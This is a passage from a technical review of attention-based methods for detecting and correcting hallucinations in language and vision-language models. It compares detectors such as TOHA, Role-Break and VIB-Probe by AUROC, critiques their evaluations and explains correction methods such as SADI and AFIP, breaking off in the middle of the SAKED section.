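Despite its topological definition, TOHA's score is fairly close to a measure of attention concentration. One valid set of links joins each answer token to the earlier token it attends to most, so the total length can never exceed the sum of those links. A token that takes 90% of its attention from the prompt, but spreads it evenly over 30 words, has no direct link to the prompt shorter than 0.97 and is treated as almost detached from it. If every answer token attends strongly to its predecessor, the score is low even when only the first one attends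 to the prompt, so TOHA favours some of the same behaviour as RAUQ. The higher divergence for hallucinated answers also fits the finding that wrong answers have more diffuse attention.

TOHA calculates the divergence within single heads and averages up to ten of them, so it doesn't measure disagreement between heads either. It chooses the heads that best separate about 100 labelled answers. The same four heads in Mistral-7B, and the same three in Llama-2-7B, stood out across multiple datasets. In van Dijk's study, the regression selected no head on all four datasets. The tasks may explain the difference, since all of TOHA's datasets supply a text to answer from, while van Dijk's include trivia and mathematics.

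Many of TOHA's heads rank among the model's top 25 copying heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. That makes sense for a model that should be taking its answer from a passage. Bazarova and colleagues also report that these heads often attend strongly to the first token when the model hallucinates, as copying heads are known to do when there is nothing to copy. But the first token belongs to the prompt, so strong attention to it should shorten the links between the answer and the prompt and make the answer look more grounded. The two findings are consistent only if hallucinated words attend less strongly to the first token than grounded words do to their sources.

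The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B.

| Dataset | TOHA | Perplexity | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| MS MARCO (long answers) | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| CNN/DailyMail and recent news (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

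TOHA does best on SQuAD and CoQA, and the labels may be part of the reason. On those two datasets, an answer counted as grounded if it matched the reference exactly, and as hallucinated if it had little overlap with the reference and GPT-4o confirmed the error. The evaluation excluded answers in between. SQuAD's reference answers are phrases from the passage, so "grounded" there is close to "copied", and copying is what copying heads do. On the summaries, where the labels don't depend on an exact match, TOHA ties with maximum entropy or loses to it. Maximum entropy also beats TOHA on CoQA with Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.85 to 0.79.

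### Heads that attend to the same words

In *CoFact*, Li, Wang and colleagues report that attention heads in a text model concentrate on the same tokens, which wastes capacity and makes hallucination more likely. This seems to be the reverse of the fault in images, where Li, Liu and colleagues found that heads align on a real object and diverge on a hallucinated one.

CoFact adjusts how much each attention head contributes as the model generates text. It scores each head on utility, the squared change in the layer's output when that head is left out, and redundancy, the average cosine similarity between the head's attention map and those of the other heads in the layer. It multiplies each score by its own coefficient, subtracts redundancy from utility, and applies a softmax to get each head's new share of the output. Of the four methods, only CoFact actually compares heads with each other,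 through the redundancy term.

CoFact is a correction method, so it has no AUROC to compare with perplexity's. It raised the share of truthful answers to TruthfulQA's open-ended questions on all six models, by 3.8 points (Mistral-7B v0.2) to 18.4 points (Llama-2-7B, from 49.4% to 67.8%). With Llama-3-8B, the gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions were much smaller, at 1.3 and 2.1 points, or about 47 and 77 more truthful answers out of 3,610 on each dataset.

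It isn't clear that diversity produced these gains. Li, Wang and colleagues also tried giving every head an equal share on Llama-2-7B, which does nothing to favour heads that differ. Truthfulness still rose to 64.4%, most of the way to CoFact's 67.8%. But informativeness fell from 90.2% to 67.3%, whereas CoFact raised it to 93.7%, and a model can avoid falsehoods by saying very little. Better evidence for diversity comes from removing only CoFact's redundancy penalty, which cut truthfulness on the same model to 58.1% and informativeness to 86.5%.

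The evidence that attention heads overlap is weaker. It comes from one layer of Llama-2-7B answering one question, "What colors do dogs see?" Without CoFact, most pairs of heads had a similarity above 0.85, and with it many fell below 0.75. The paper does not compare head similarity between right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show that overlap is associated with hallucination.

High similarity may not mean that the heads agree. Suppose two heads each put 75% of their attention on the first token, a typical sink, and the other 25% on different words. Their cosine similarity is 0.90. CoFact also compares whole attention maps, which have a row for every token so far, and the first row is identical in every head because the first token can attend only to itself. Two heads can therefore look redundant while attending to different parts of the question.

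CoFact does not refute the image findings, and the results may differ because the tasks differ. The evidence for a word like "bus" is in one part of the image, so it is useful for heads to converge there, though they can also usefully attend to different details of the bus. Answering a question may require attention to several words, such as "colors", "dogs" and "see", and heads that all focus on one will miss the others. If so, the heads need to cover the relevant tokens collectively, and both too much agreement and too much scatter could be bad.

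Diverse heads could plausibly help by gathering scattered evidence, but CoFact's results don't particularly support this explanation. If it were right, the largest gains should come on questions such as HotpotQA's, which require facts from several passages. Li, Wang and colleagues did not test those. Their large gains were on TruthfulQA, whose difficulty lies in popular misconceptions. A direct test would remove the sinks, then compare head similarity for right and wrong answers, separately for questions that need one fact and those that need several. The same experiment could test Matys and colleagues' prediction that heads grow more alike in unreliable text.

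### Errors against the text and errors of knowledge

The four methods were tested on different kinds of mistake. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) distinguish two of them. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the input or go beyond it, while extrinsic ones have no support in the model's training data, as when a model describes an animal that doesn't exist. These terms have different meanings when applied to objects in images. An intrinsic hallucination can still be true. If the passage says that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer is correct but contradicts the passage.

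The experiments covered six models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. The tests for extrinsic errors used questions drawn from Wikipedia and questions about invented entities. The tests for intrinsic errors used questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, passages that contradict themselves and passages that contradict common knowledge. Besides RAUQ, the experiments included versions of it that replace attention to the preceding token with average attention to the input or to all earlier tokens.

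Semantic entropy did best on extrinsic errors. This method samples answers to the same question, ten in this case, and measures how much their meanings vary. A model that lacks a fact tends to generate a different answer each time. Semantic entropy did poorly on intrinsic errors, apparently because a confusing passage repeatedly leads the model to the same wrong answer. The attention versions did best on these errors. With Qwen2.5-7B and self-contradictory passages, AUROC was 0.722 for attention to the input, 0.709 for the original RAUQ, 0.504 for perplexity and 0.469 for semantic entropy. Averaging over all heads gave 0.703, so singling out one head per layer made little difference.

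It is tempting to conclude that attention reveals whether a model is using its source. The formula suggests a duller explanation. A head's weights sum to one, so its *average* weight over an input of 300 tokens cannot exceed 0.0033. The attention term in RAUQ's formula then almost vanishes, leaving $c_i\approx\alpha P_i$ for every token except the first, which keeps $c_1=P_1$. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the uncertainty becomes approximately

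$$-\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P_i+\frac{T-1}{T}\log\frac1\alpha$$

The first part is the logarithm of perplexity. The second depends only on the answer's length. With $\alpha=0.2$, it is 0 for one token, 1.29 for five and 1.53 for twenty. If the code follows the printed formulas, the jump from 0.504 to 0.722 may come largely from answer length. The version using all earlier tokens also scored 0.722, which is consistent with this explanation, though Hajji and colleagues attribute it to generally low attention values. They also chose $\alpha$ to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks. Answer length should have been one of the baselines.

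Other evidence for the link with source texts doesn't depend on that formula, including TOHA's results, though the reservation about copied answers still applies to them. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) measured attention entropy at the last token in the first layer of several models. On HaluEval-QA, where each question comes with a passage of evidence, entropy was higher for hallucinated items, with AUROCs from 0.866 to 0.941. The effect did not carry over to datasets without such a passage. This pattern would be expected if the heads concentrate on supporting text when it exists, but entropy can also rise with length, so the result needs the same check.

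Errors of knowledge produce a different signal. Van Dijk's detector did well on TriviaQA, where the model was given no passage, but much of its signal appeared before the model began its answer. The detector seems to detect that the question is unfamiliar to the model, which is useful for a warning but can't show which word is wrong.

Confident errors are the hardest to catch. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that most of the wrong answers RAUQ had rated as safe were common misconceptions. The theory of Ostmeier and colleagues would predict this, because if training settles the attention behind whatever a model has seen often, a popular falsehood should produce attention as settled as a fact does.

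## Building and testing a detector

The simplest detector for image descriptions flags a possible hallucination when a single attention measure crosses a threshold. Jiang and colleagues did this with SVAR, their summary of how much attention goes to the image in layers 5 to 18, and got an AUROC of about 74% on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. When they gave a small neural network the visual attention ratio of every head in those layers, the AUROC rose to 90.19%. Most later detectors also keep the heads separate and train a classifier on labelled words to weight them.

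### One number per head

The network has 448 inputs, one for each head in 14 layers of 32 heads. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 80% of their 6,239 object words and tested it on the rest, then did the same with other ranges of layers.

| Layers | AUROC | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89.57% | 82.61% | 66.22% |
| 5–18 | 90.19% | 84.46% | 72.34% |
| 19–26 | 87.34% | 81.49% | 68.88% |
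| 27–31 | 84.30% | 77.72% | 63.56% |
| All | 90.28% | 84.46% | 71.28% |

Recall here must be the share of hallucinated words that the network caught. If it were the share of grounded words identified correctly, accuracy could not exceed about 81% with a recall of 72%. Assuming the test words had the same mix of grounded and hallucinated words as the full set, the network for layers 5 to 18 wrongly flagged about one in ten grounded words. Labeling every word as grounded would have given an accuracy of 70.5%.

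Jiang and colleagues see these results as support for the special role of layers 5 to 18. But those layers beat the first five by only 0.6 points, and with about 1,250 test words AUROC is uncertain by about a point. The first five layers also do surprisingly well for layers that Jiang and colleagues describe as handling low-level image processing. The likely reason is that the image's share of attention falls as the caption gets longer, so these inputs indicate how late a word comes, and late words are more often hallucinated. The network could learn this pattern without any information about whether the object is in the picture.

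### Role-Break's four sources

*Role-Break in Attention Heads* records more about each head by measuring what share of its attention goes to each of four sources: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the image, the user's text and the text the model has written so far. These shares, $\pi_{\text{sys}}$, $\pi_{\text{img}}$, $\pi_{\text{txt}}$ and $\pi_{\text{slf}}$, add up to one.

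Averaging a head's shares over many grounded words gives what the paper calls the head's "faithful role". These roles are very stable, with a correlation of at least 0.9999 between those calculated from two random halves of the grounded words. A "role-break" is a departure from the head's faithful role.

Since the four shares sum to one, three numbers are enough to describe them. The detector uses three log-ratios:

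$$u_1=\sqrt{\tfrac34}\,\Big[\tfrac13\big(\log\pi_{\text{sys}}+\log\pi_{\text{img}}+\log\pi_{\text{txt}}\big)-\log\pi_{\text{slf}}\Big]$$

$$u_2=\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,\Big[\log\pi_{\text{img}}-\tfrac12\big(\log\pi_{\text{sys}}+\log\pi_{\text{txt}}\big)\Big]$$

$$u_3=\sqrt{\tfrac12}\,\Big[\log\pi_{\text{sys}}-\log\pi_{\text{txt}}\Big]$$

The coordinate $u_1$ compares attention to all the model's inputs with attention to the text it has generated, $u_2$ compares the image with the two kinds of prompt text, and $u_3$ compares the two kinds of prompt text with each other. If a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the image and 0.2 to each of the other three sources, $u_1$ is 0.20, $u_2$ is 0.57 and $u_3$ is 0. If the image's share then drops to 0.1 and the generated text's share rises to 0.5, $u_1$ falls to −0.99 and $u_2$ to −0.57.

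The detector then subtracts the head's average for grounded words from each log-ratio and divides the result by the head's standard deviation for those words. If $u_2$ for this head is usually 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.40, the second case is 2.7 standard deviations below average. LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads produce 3,072 such numbers. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the word is hallucinated.

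The researchers tested the detector on six models and four benchmarks. POPE and AMBER use yes/no questions, and AMBER also asks about attributes and relations. The other two benchmarks use captions, with labels on individual object words in COCO and on passages that experts marked as inaccurate in M-HalDetect. The mean AUROC was 93.23%, with 96.95% on the yes/no questions and 89.52% on the captions. The detector beat all six comparison methods in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark.

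### Why separate heads help

Most of the encoding is unnecessary. The table gives AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B using each head's four raw shares, the full encoding, and the full encoding averaged over the heads in each layer.

| Benchmark | Raw shares, separate heads | Full encoding, separate heads | Full encoding, averaged heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 97.06% | 96.97% | 94.75% |
| AMBER | 98.07% | 98.11% | 92.21% |
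| M-HalDetect | 85.06% | 85.27% | 76.15% |
| COCO captions | 92.62% | 93.11% | 81.80% |

Averaging the heads costs up to 11 points, while the log-ratios and faithful roles make almost no difference. For the roles, this follows from the algebra of a linear classifier. If a head's usual value is $\mu$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma$, then

$$w\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{w}{\sigma}\,x-\frac{w\mu}{\sigma}$$

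so the classifier can get the same result from the raw value $x$ by using a different weight and a different constant. The high AUROC therefore does not show that departures from a role explain hallucination. The paper itself leaves open whether the departures cause the error, follow from it or reflect an attempt to correct it.

Averaging hurts detection so much because the heads change in different directions. Within a single model and task, more attention to the image correlates with hallucination in some heads and with correct words in others. The overall relationship between image attention and hallucination also reverses between POPE and COCO captions. Opposing changes cancel out in an average, but a classifier can give each head its own positive or negative weight.

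LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinated caption words formed three clusters when grouped by how the heads' attention shares departed from normal: one with extra attention to the image, one with extra attention to the model's own text, and one with reduced attention to the image. A rule that flags low image attention would miss the first cluster.

### What the detector does not measure

Role-Break doesn't measure where in the image a head attends. Two heads that each give the image 40% of their attention have the same image share, even if one focuses on a bus and the other on empty sky. Like HaloProbe's results, Role-Break's success therefore supports keeping heads separate, but it doesn't show that spatial disagreement between them signals hallucination.

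One of the comparison methods, DHCP, does use the spatial information. As *Role-Break in Attention Heads* implements it, DHCP feeds a neural network the attention weight that every head gives to every image token, about 590,000 numbers for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its AUROC on that model's COCO captions was only 81.95%, compared with 92.93% for Role-Break in the same test. Overfitting could explain the gap, because a network with that many inputs can easily overfit a few thousand labelled words, so the result doesn't show that location is useless. On MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image tokens, DHCP reached 91.35% and Role-Break 93.97%. A better test would be to add the disagreement measure $D$ for each layer to Role-Break's inputs, only 32 extra numbers, and see whether the AUROC improves.

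Word position may also explain part of Role-Break's performance on captions, because the share of attention on the model's own text grows as that text gets longer. Using only the first quarter of the layers gave a mean AUROC of 91.9% on COCO captions, close to the 94.6% for all layers in the same comparison. On POPE, where the answer always comes at the same point, the first quarter gave only 79.1%, compared with 96.5% for all layers. We would expect this pattern if early layers mainly reveal position.

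The word's identity could also help a detector. Role-Break uses attention from the word the model has just written, so it flags a hallucination one step late, and the attention can reflect which word it was. Some objects are hallucinated far more often than others, and a classifier could learn to flag "book" or "cup" wherever they appear. For POPE, the researchers checked that the answer alone ("yes" or "no") gave an AUROC of exactly 50%. The equivalent check for captions would be a baseline that uses only the object's name, its position and whether the caption has already mentioned it. An attention detector should have to beat this baseline, since the baseline doesn't use attention.

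### Yes/no answers and token probabilities

The scores on yes/no questions overstate the detector's practical performance. For each question, the researchers supplied the model with both "yes" and "no" as answers and tested whether the detector could identify the wrong one. A model that can answer the question will assign the wrong answer a much lower probability, so the probability of the supplied answer is already a strong signal without any training. On POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, it had an AUROC of 93.30%, which Role-Break improved modestly to 96.98%.

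The researchers also tried reversing the model's answer whenever the detector classified it as hallucinated. Because each question has only two possible answers, the accuracy after reversal equals the detector's accuracy at judging the original answers. Reversal raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE from 86.4% to 89.3%. The gain was larger on AMBER, from 83.5% to 91.3%, but close to zero on POPE's adversarial questions, where a detector would be most useful.

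Token probabilities are much weaker on captions. In the same study, the word's probability had an AUROC of 48.56% on LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO captions, no better than guessing. But when Wen and colleagues tested their attention-drift detector on the same model, they got 71.5% from the word's probability and 72.6% from predictive entropy. Tests that seem similar can give very different results, so researchers need to run these baselines on their own data.

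DHCP is an even more striking example because its AUROC on POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B was 93.77% in the Role-Break study but 60.7% in Wen and colleagues' study. The latter study averaged attention across heads before passing it to DHCP, and it appears to have scored the answers the model gave rather than both possible answers. Either change could make the task harder. Comparing detectors across papers by AUROC is therefore risky even when the model, benchmark and method have the same names.

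### Head outputs, drift and uncertainty heads

Three other detectors use different signals. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VIB-Probe*, use what each head passes on, which depends on the values it collects as well as its attention weights. For LLaVA-1.5-7B this gives 131,072 numbers per token. A neural network compresses them to 256 before classifying the token, and its training loss combines two terms:

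$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(q(z\mid v)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the full set of head outputs and $q(z\mid v)$ is the distribution of the compressed version $z$. The KL term pulls that distribution towards the same standard normal distribution for every input, which penalises the network for keeping details that don't help it classify. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

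The penalty seems to matter. Without it, performance on M-HalDetect with LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 82.35% to 71.91% by AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. (A random detector's AUPRC equals the share of items that are hallucinated, so the same figure can be good on one dataset and poor on another.)

Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 75.24% for VIB-Probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO captions, while the Role-Break study got 91.01% with the same method. The main reason is probably that Zhang and colleagues classify whole sentences using the signals at the last token, while the Role-Break study classifies individual object words. On the same words, Role-Break's own detector scored 92.93%, less than two points above VIB-Probe. It has 3,073 trained parameters, compared with VIB-Probe's 135 million.

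Wen and colleagues' detector combines attention drift between layers with a masking test. The table lists its AUROCs alongside those of SVAR and predictive entropy on the same test data. For VOC, the researchers made yes/no questions from the Pascal VOC image collection.

| Model | Test | Attention drift | SVAR | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO captions | 87.4% | 80.9% | 72.6% |
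| | POPE | 81.4% | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| | VOC | 94.9% | 85.9% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | COCO captions | 82.6% | 74.2% | 65.4% |
| | POPE | 82.5% | 70.1% | 80.8% |
| | VOC | 92.1% | 67.0% | 90.9% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | COCO captions | 87.1% | 82.5% | 62.4% |
| | POPE | 81.1% | 62.5% | 83.2% |
| | VOC | 92.8% | 72.2% | 89.9% |

Attention clearly helps on captions. On POPE, predictive entropy does about as well as the full detector and needs neither training nor a second run on a masked image. SVAR does much worse on POPE than on captions in all three models, as we might expect if the direction of image attention depends on the task.

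For text-only models, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, train an "uncertainty head", which is a separate small transformer, not an attention head. For each token, it receives the attention that every head in the language model gives to the one to five preceding tokens, plus the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. It scores individual factual claims rather than whole answers, so it can mark a single false statement in a biography.

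On biographies written by Mistral-7B, the uncertainty head had an AUPRC of 66.0%, compared with 49.6% for the best untrained method, 41.6% for the best score based only on token probabilities, and 29.1% for guessing. Removing token probabilities from its inputs lowered its score on the development data only from 64.2% to 61.7%, so attention supplied most of the useful information. The 128 heads most correlated with the labels did as well as all 1,024, so the signal was concentrated in a minority of heads. Like RAUQ, TOHA and van Dijk's probe, this detector measures heads individually and does not test whether they disagree.

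### New images, tasks and models

A fair test has to put all the words from one image in the same set, either training or test. Words from the same caption share a picture and much of their text, so if they are split between the sets, a classifier may recognise the caption instead of learning a general sign of hallucination. Wen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and the Role-Break study all split their data by image.

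Jiang and colleagues don't state whether they split their data by image. Their images supplied about three object words each. If they split the words at random, a test word from such an image would have a 96% chance of sharing its image with at least one training word. However, the Role-Break study used nearly the same inputs, the image share of every head, and got an AUROC of 91.87% with a split by image. Any leakage in Jiang and colleagues' study therefore probably didn't inflate its result by much.

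Splitting the data by image still tests a detector only on new images of the same kind. Wen and colleagues also trained their detector on one benchmark and tested it on another. The last column gives the AUROC of predictive entropy on the target benchmark, taken from their other tests.

| Model | Training → test | Transferred detector | Detector trained on the target | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
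| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE → VOC | 86.7% | 94.9% | 85.8% |
| | VOC → POPE | 74.8% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | POPE → VOC | 82.6% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| | VOC → POPE | 75.5% | 81.1% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE → VOC | 87.6% | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| | VOC → POPE | 74.4% | 82.5% | 80.8% |
| | POPE → AMBER objects | 73.2% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| | POPE → AMBER attributes | 76.7% | 80.8% | 79.0% |
| | POPE → AMBER relations | 66.4% | 73.1% | 55.4% |

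The transferred detector did better than DHCP in all nine cases, which Wen and colleagues present as evidence that it generalises. But predictive entropy beat the detector in seven of them. Entropy would usually be the better choice for checking yes/no answers on an unfamiliar kind of image when there are no labelled examples.

Moving from yes/no questions to captions is a bigger change, and the flip in the direction of image attention suggests that detectors may do worse. Zhang and colleagues trained on POPE's "popular" questions and tested on the expert-labelled captions of M-HalDetect. A simple probe on the model's last hidden state lost 32.4% of its performance, and VIB-Probe lost less. VIB-Probe also worked fairly well on rotated, blurred and brightened images, although its AUROC on POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 96.52% to 88.78%.

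Shelmanov and colleagues found that their uncertainty head transferred well between topics. Trained only on English biographies, it had an AUPRC of 39.5% on claims about books, compared with 17.1% for the best untrained method and 11.0% for guessing. Its advantage shrank on question answering. It scored 42.0% on TruthfulQA, against 40.8% for perplexity, and on the medical questions of MedQUAD it scored slightly lower than the probability of the answer.

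Each new model needs its own classifier, because head 25 in one model has no counterpart in another and the number of inputs changes. The labelled text may be reusable, though. To train a detector for Gemma 2, Shelmanov and colleagues had Gemma process text that Mistral had written and GPT-4o had labelled. The detector's AUPRC was 43.5%, compared with 46.1% for one trained on Gemma's own text and 30.7% for the best untrained method.

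A small number of labels may be enough for a simple task. Trained on 50 grounded and 50 hallucinated answers, Role-Break had an AUROC of 93.64% on POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 96.94% when trained on the full set. The probability of the answer does about as well without any labels, so this result does not show that so few examples would be enough for captions.

### How many alarms are false

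AUROC hides the effect of how common hallucinations are. Let $b$ be the share of object words that are hallucinated, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of grounded words on which it raises a false alarm. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}$$

In Jiang and colleagues' data, 29.5% of object words were hallucinated. The table shows the results per 1,000 words for a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and falsely flags 10% of grounded words. The hallucination rate in the middle row is close to the rate in Zohrabi and colleagues' data.

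| Share hallucinated | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.5% | 236 | 71 | 77% |
| 16% | 128 | 84 | 60% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |

In all three rows, the detector catches 80% of hallucinations and has a 10% false-alarm rate. But when a model hallucinates only 5% of its object words, seven in ten alarms are false. Getting back to 77% precision without catching fewer hallucinations would require cutting the false-alarm rate to about 1.3%. With the same detector, the share of alarms that are false will grow as models improve and hallucinate less.

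False alarms also add up over a caption. If a caption correctly names eight objects, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, the caption has a 57% chance of containing at least one false alarm. Automatically deleting every flagged word would then remove a lot of accurate description, but the detector could still help choose which captions a person should check.

Plain accuracy makes a useless detector look good when hallucinations are rare. Zohrabi and colleagues point out that a detector that labeled every object word as correct would score over 84% on their data. When Wen and colleagues tested seven methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions, accuracy ranged only from 86.6% to 87.6%, while AUROC ranged from 63.6% to 82.6%.

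The rate of hallucination also varies within a caption, and HaloProbe, Zohrabi and colleagues' detector, takes this into account. One classifier learns from attention and the model's confidence, using data rebalanced so that half the words are hallucinated at every combination of position and repetition. It therefore can't score well just by recognising late words. A second classifier estimates how often words at that position, with that history of repetition, are correct in ordinary captions. If the first gives a probability $p$ that the word is correct and the second gives $g$, Bayes' rule combines them:

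$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{pg}{pg+(1-p)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal signals look suspicious, with $p=0.3$. Early in a caption, where 95% of similar words are correct, the combined probability is 0.89, so the word is probably still correct. Late in a caption, where only 60% are correct, the combined probability is 0.39. Keeping the two parts separate also makes it easier to move the detector to a setting with a different rate of hallucination. Only the second part needs replacing, as long as the internal signals for correct and hallucinated words stay the same.

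### Access and cost

All these detectors need access to the model's internals. Closed models offered through an API generally return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights. A user could instead give the image and the finished caption to an open model and run a detector on that model. Results on M-HalDetect give some reason to think this could work. Its captions are fixed, so most of the models tested on it must have been processing text they did not generate, and Role-Break's AUROCs were between 82% and 86%. But such a detector would pick up the open model's uncertainty, and could miss mistakes that both models make.

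Even with an open model, the attention weights may not be available by default. Most systems run transformers with fast attention kernels, which are optimised routines that calculate each head's output in small blocks and never store the full table of weights. A developer can switch to a slower routine, or recalculate the weights for just the current token from its query and the stored keys. VIB-Probe needs neither workaround, because it uses the head outputs, which the fast kernels return.

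Newer designs may also have fewer attention maps to read. Qwen3.5-9B uses full attention in only 8 of its 32 layers, which leaves Role-Break with 128 heads and 384 inputs. Role-Break still reached an AUROC of 96.04% on COCO captions, but VIB-Probe did slightly better on this model, with 97.37%.

The calculations themselves take little compute for most of these methods. Role-Break needs four sums per head and one logistic regression. Shelmanov and colleagues' uncertainty head added 4.9% to the running time of Mistral-7B and took up 40 MB of memory. Wen and colleagues' detector needs more compute because the model has to process a masked copy of the image for each word the detector checks. The version that uses only attention drift avoids this and does almost as well on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions.

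Labelling can cost more than running the detector. Shelmanov and colleagues paid about $100 for GPT-4o to label 68,241 claims from one model's biographies, and used about 150 GPU hours to train and tune each detector. The automatic labels agreed with human ones for 97% of a sample of English claims but only 83% of German ones. Labelling every German claim as true would have been right 80.6% of the time, because only 19.4% were false. A detector's German score may therefore depend as much on GPT-4o's mistakes as on the detector's.

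## Correcting attention while the model writes

Several research groups have gone beyond detecting hallucinations and tried to correct them while the model is writing, by changing its internal values just before it chooses the next token. Their methods need no training, but each has settings to tune for the model. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, some of them more than halve CHAIR-S, partly because the captions name fewer objects, both real and hallucinated.

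### Adding the average head

Jiang and colleagues make the simplest change. For each image token $i$, they average the absolute logits of all $H$ heads in a layer and add a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of that average to every head's logit:

$$s_h(i)\leftarrow s_h(i)+\frac{\alpha}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}|s_k(i)|$$

For LLaVA-1.5, they do this in layers 5 to 18 with $\alpha=0.5$ and leave the logits of text tokens unchanged. A patch that many heads score highly gets a large boost, which should shift heads that attend elsewhere towards it.

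Suppose a layer has five heads and we look at two patches, one on an object and one in the background. Four heads have logits of 3.0 on the object and 0.5 on the background. The fifth head has drifted, and its logits are reversed, at 0.5 and 3.0. The object gets only 8% of the attention that this head divides between the two patches. The average absolute logits are 2.5 and 1.0, so the method adds 1.25 to the object and 0.5 to the background. The drifting head's logits become 1.75 and 3.5, and the object's share rises to 15%.

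Taking absolute values again makes a large negative logit count as a strong response. If the four reliable heads had logits of −3.0 on the background, the average of the absolute values there would be 3.0, and the background would get a larger boost than the object.

### AFIP's penalty, recall and gate

The method of Li, Liu and colleagues is called AFIP, short for Attention-Focused Approach for Improved Image Perception. From layer 5 onwards, it does the following at each step:

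1. Select the $k$ heads whose highest absolute logit on any image token is largest.
2. For each image token, calculate the mean $A_i$ and the variance $V_i$ of those heads' absolute logits.
3. For each head, find which of the last eight text tokens has the highest logit, and retrieve the image logits $r_h(i)$ that the head had at that token.
4. Subtract the head's highest image logit from its highest text logit. If the gap is below a threshold $\tau$, add $A_i-\alpha V_i+\gamma r_h(i)$ to each image logit. Otherwise leave the head unchanged.

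The variance term penalizes disagreement, and the recalled logits are meant to counter the fading of image attention over a long caption. Step 4 is a gate that protects fluency by switching the correction off where text dominates most. A full stop or the end of a caption depends mostly on the text, and pushing attention onto the image there could make the model repeat itself. But Li, Liu and colleagues also found that the gap between text and image helps to identify hallucinations, so the gate switches the correction off where the risk of hallucination should be greatest.

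The formulas as printed sum over the $k$ selected heads but divide by all $H$, which distorts the mean and variance. If six of 32 heads are selected and all six have a logit of 3.0 on a patch, the formulas give a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 1.11, even though the heads agree perfectly. The code may divide by $k$ instead. The penalty may not matter much either way, because Li, Liu and colleagues found that changing $\alpha$ made little difference to the results.

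### SADI on two patches

Xu and colleagues replace the mean with the median, so that a few extreme heads can't distort the reference. They also vary the strength of the correction by patch and by head:

1. At each image token, take the median $C_i$ of the heads' absolute logits.
2. Calculate the standard deviation $S_i$ across heads and rescale it from 0 to 1, as described earlier.
3. Use the rescaled value to set a budget $\alpha_i$ for the patch, from about 0.25 for the least disputed to about 0.80 for the most disputed.
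4. Divide each head's distance from the median by $S_i$ and cap the result at 1. This is the head's mask, $m_h(i)$.
5. Add $\alpha_i C_i m_h(i)$ to the head's logit.

In the two-patch example, the medians are 3.0 on the object and 0.5 on the background. The four reliable heads match the medians, so their masks are 0 and nothing changes for them. The drifting head is 2.5 away from the median at both patches. The standard deviation is 1.12, so its mask reaches the cap of 1. With a budget of 0.8, its logits become

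$$0.5+0.8\times3.0=2.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3.0+0.8\times0.5=3.4$$

The object's share of the attention on the two patches rises from 8% to 38%, though the head still attends more to the background. Using the mean at the same strength would have raised the share to only 21%. The example assumes that both patches are among the most disputed in the picture. With a budget of 0.25, the object's share would be 13%.

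SADI never lowers a logit. It raises even the background patch's logit, and that patch loses attention only because other logits rise more and the softmax normalizes across them all. Text tokens, which get no boost, can lose even more attention. Suppose the drifting head also attends to one text token with a logit of 3.0.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object patch | 4% | 27% |
| Background patch | 48% | 44% |
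| Text token | 48% | 29% |

Most of the attention the object gains comes from the text, and the image's total share rises from 52% to 71%. SADI therefore moves the drifting head towards the others and also makes it attend more to the image in general.

The correction is also less selective than the example suggests. The mask measures each head's difference relative to the spread at that patch, so even small differences have a full effect when the heads nearly agree. If the heads' absolute logits at a patch were normally distributed, the average head would have a mask of 0.63. Most heads would then get a sizeable boost at most patches, whether or not they had drifted.

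### Contrasting layers in SAKED

Li, Kong and colleagues do not edit attention at all. *SAKED* uses agreement between heads to decide which layers' predictions to trust:

1. For each of five candidate layers, add up the three stability scores described earlier: overlap between heads, similarity to the previous layer's word probabilities, and similarity to the attention for the previous token.
2. Take the layer with the highest total, $l^+$, and the layer with the lowest, $l^-$.
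3. Use the logit lens on both layers to score each possible next word, and combine the two sets of scores:

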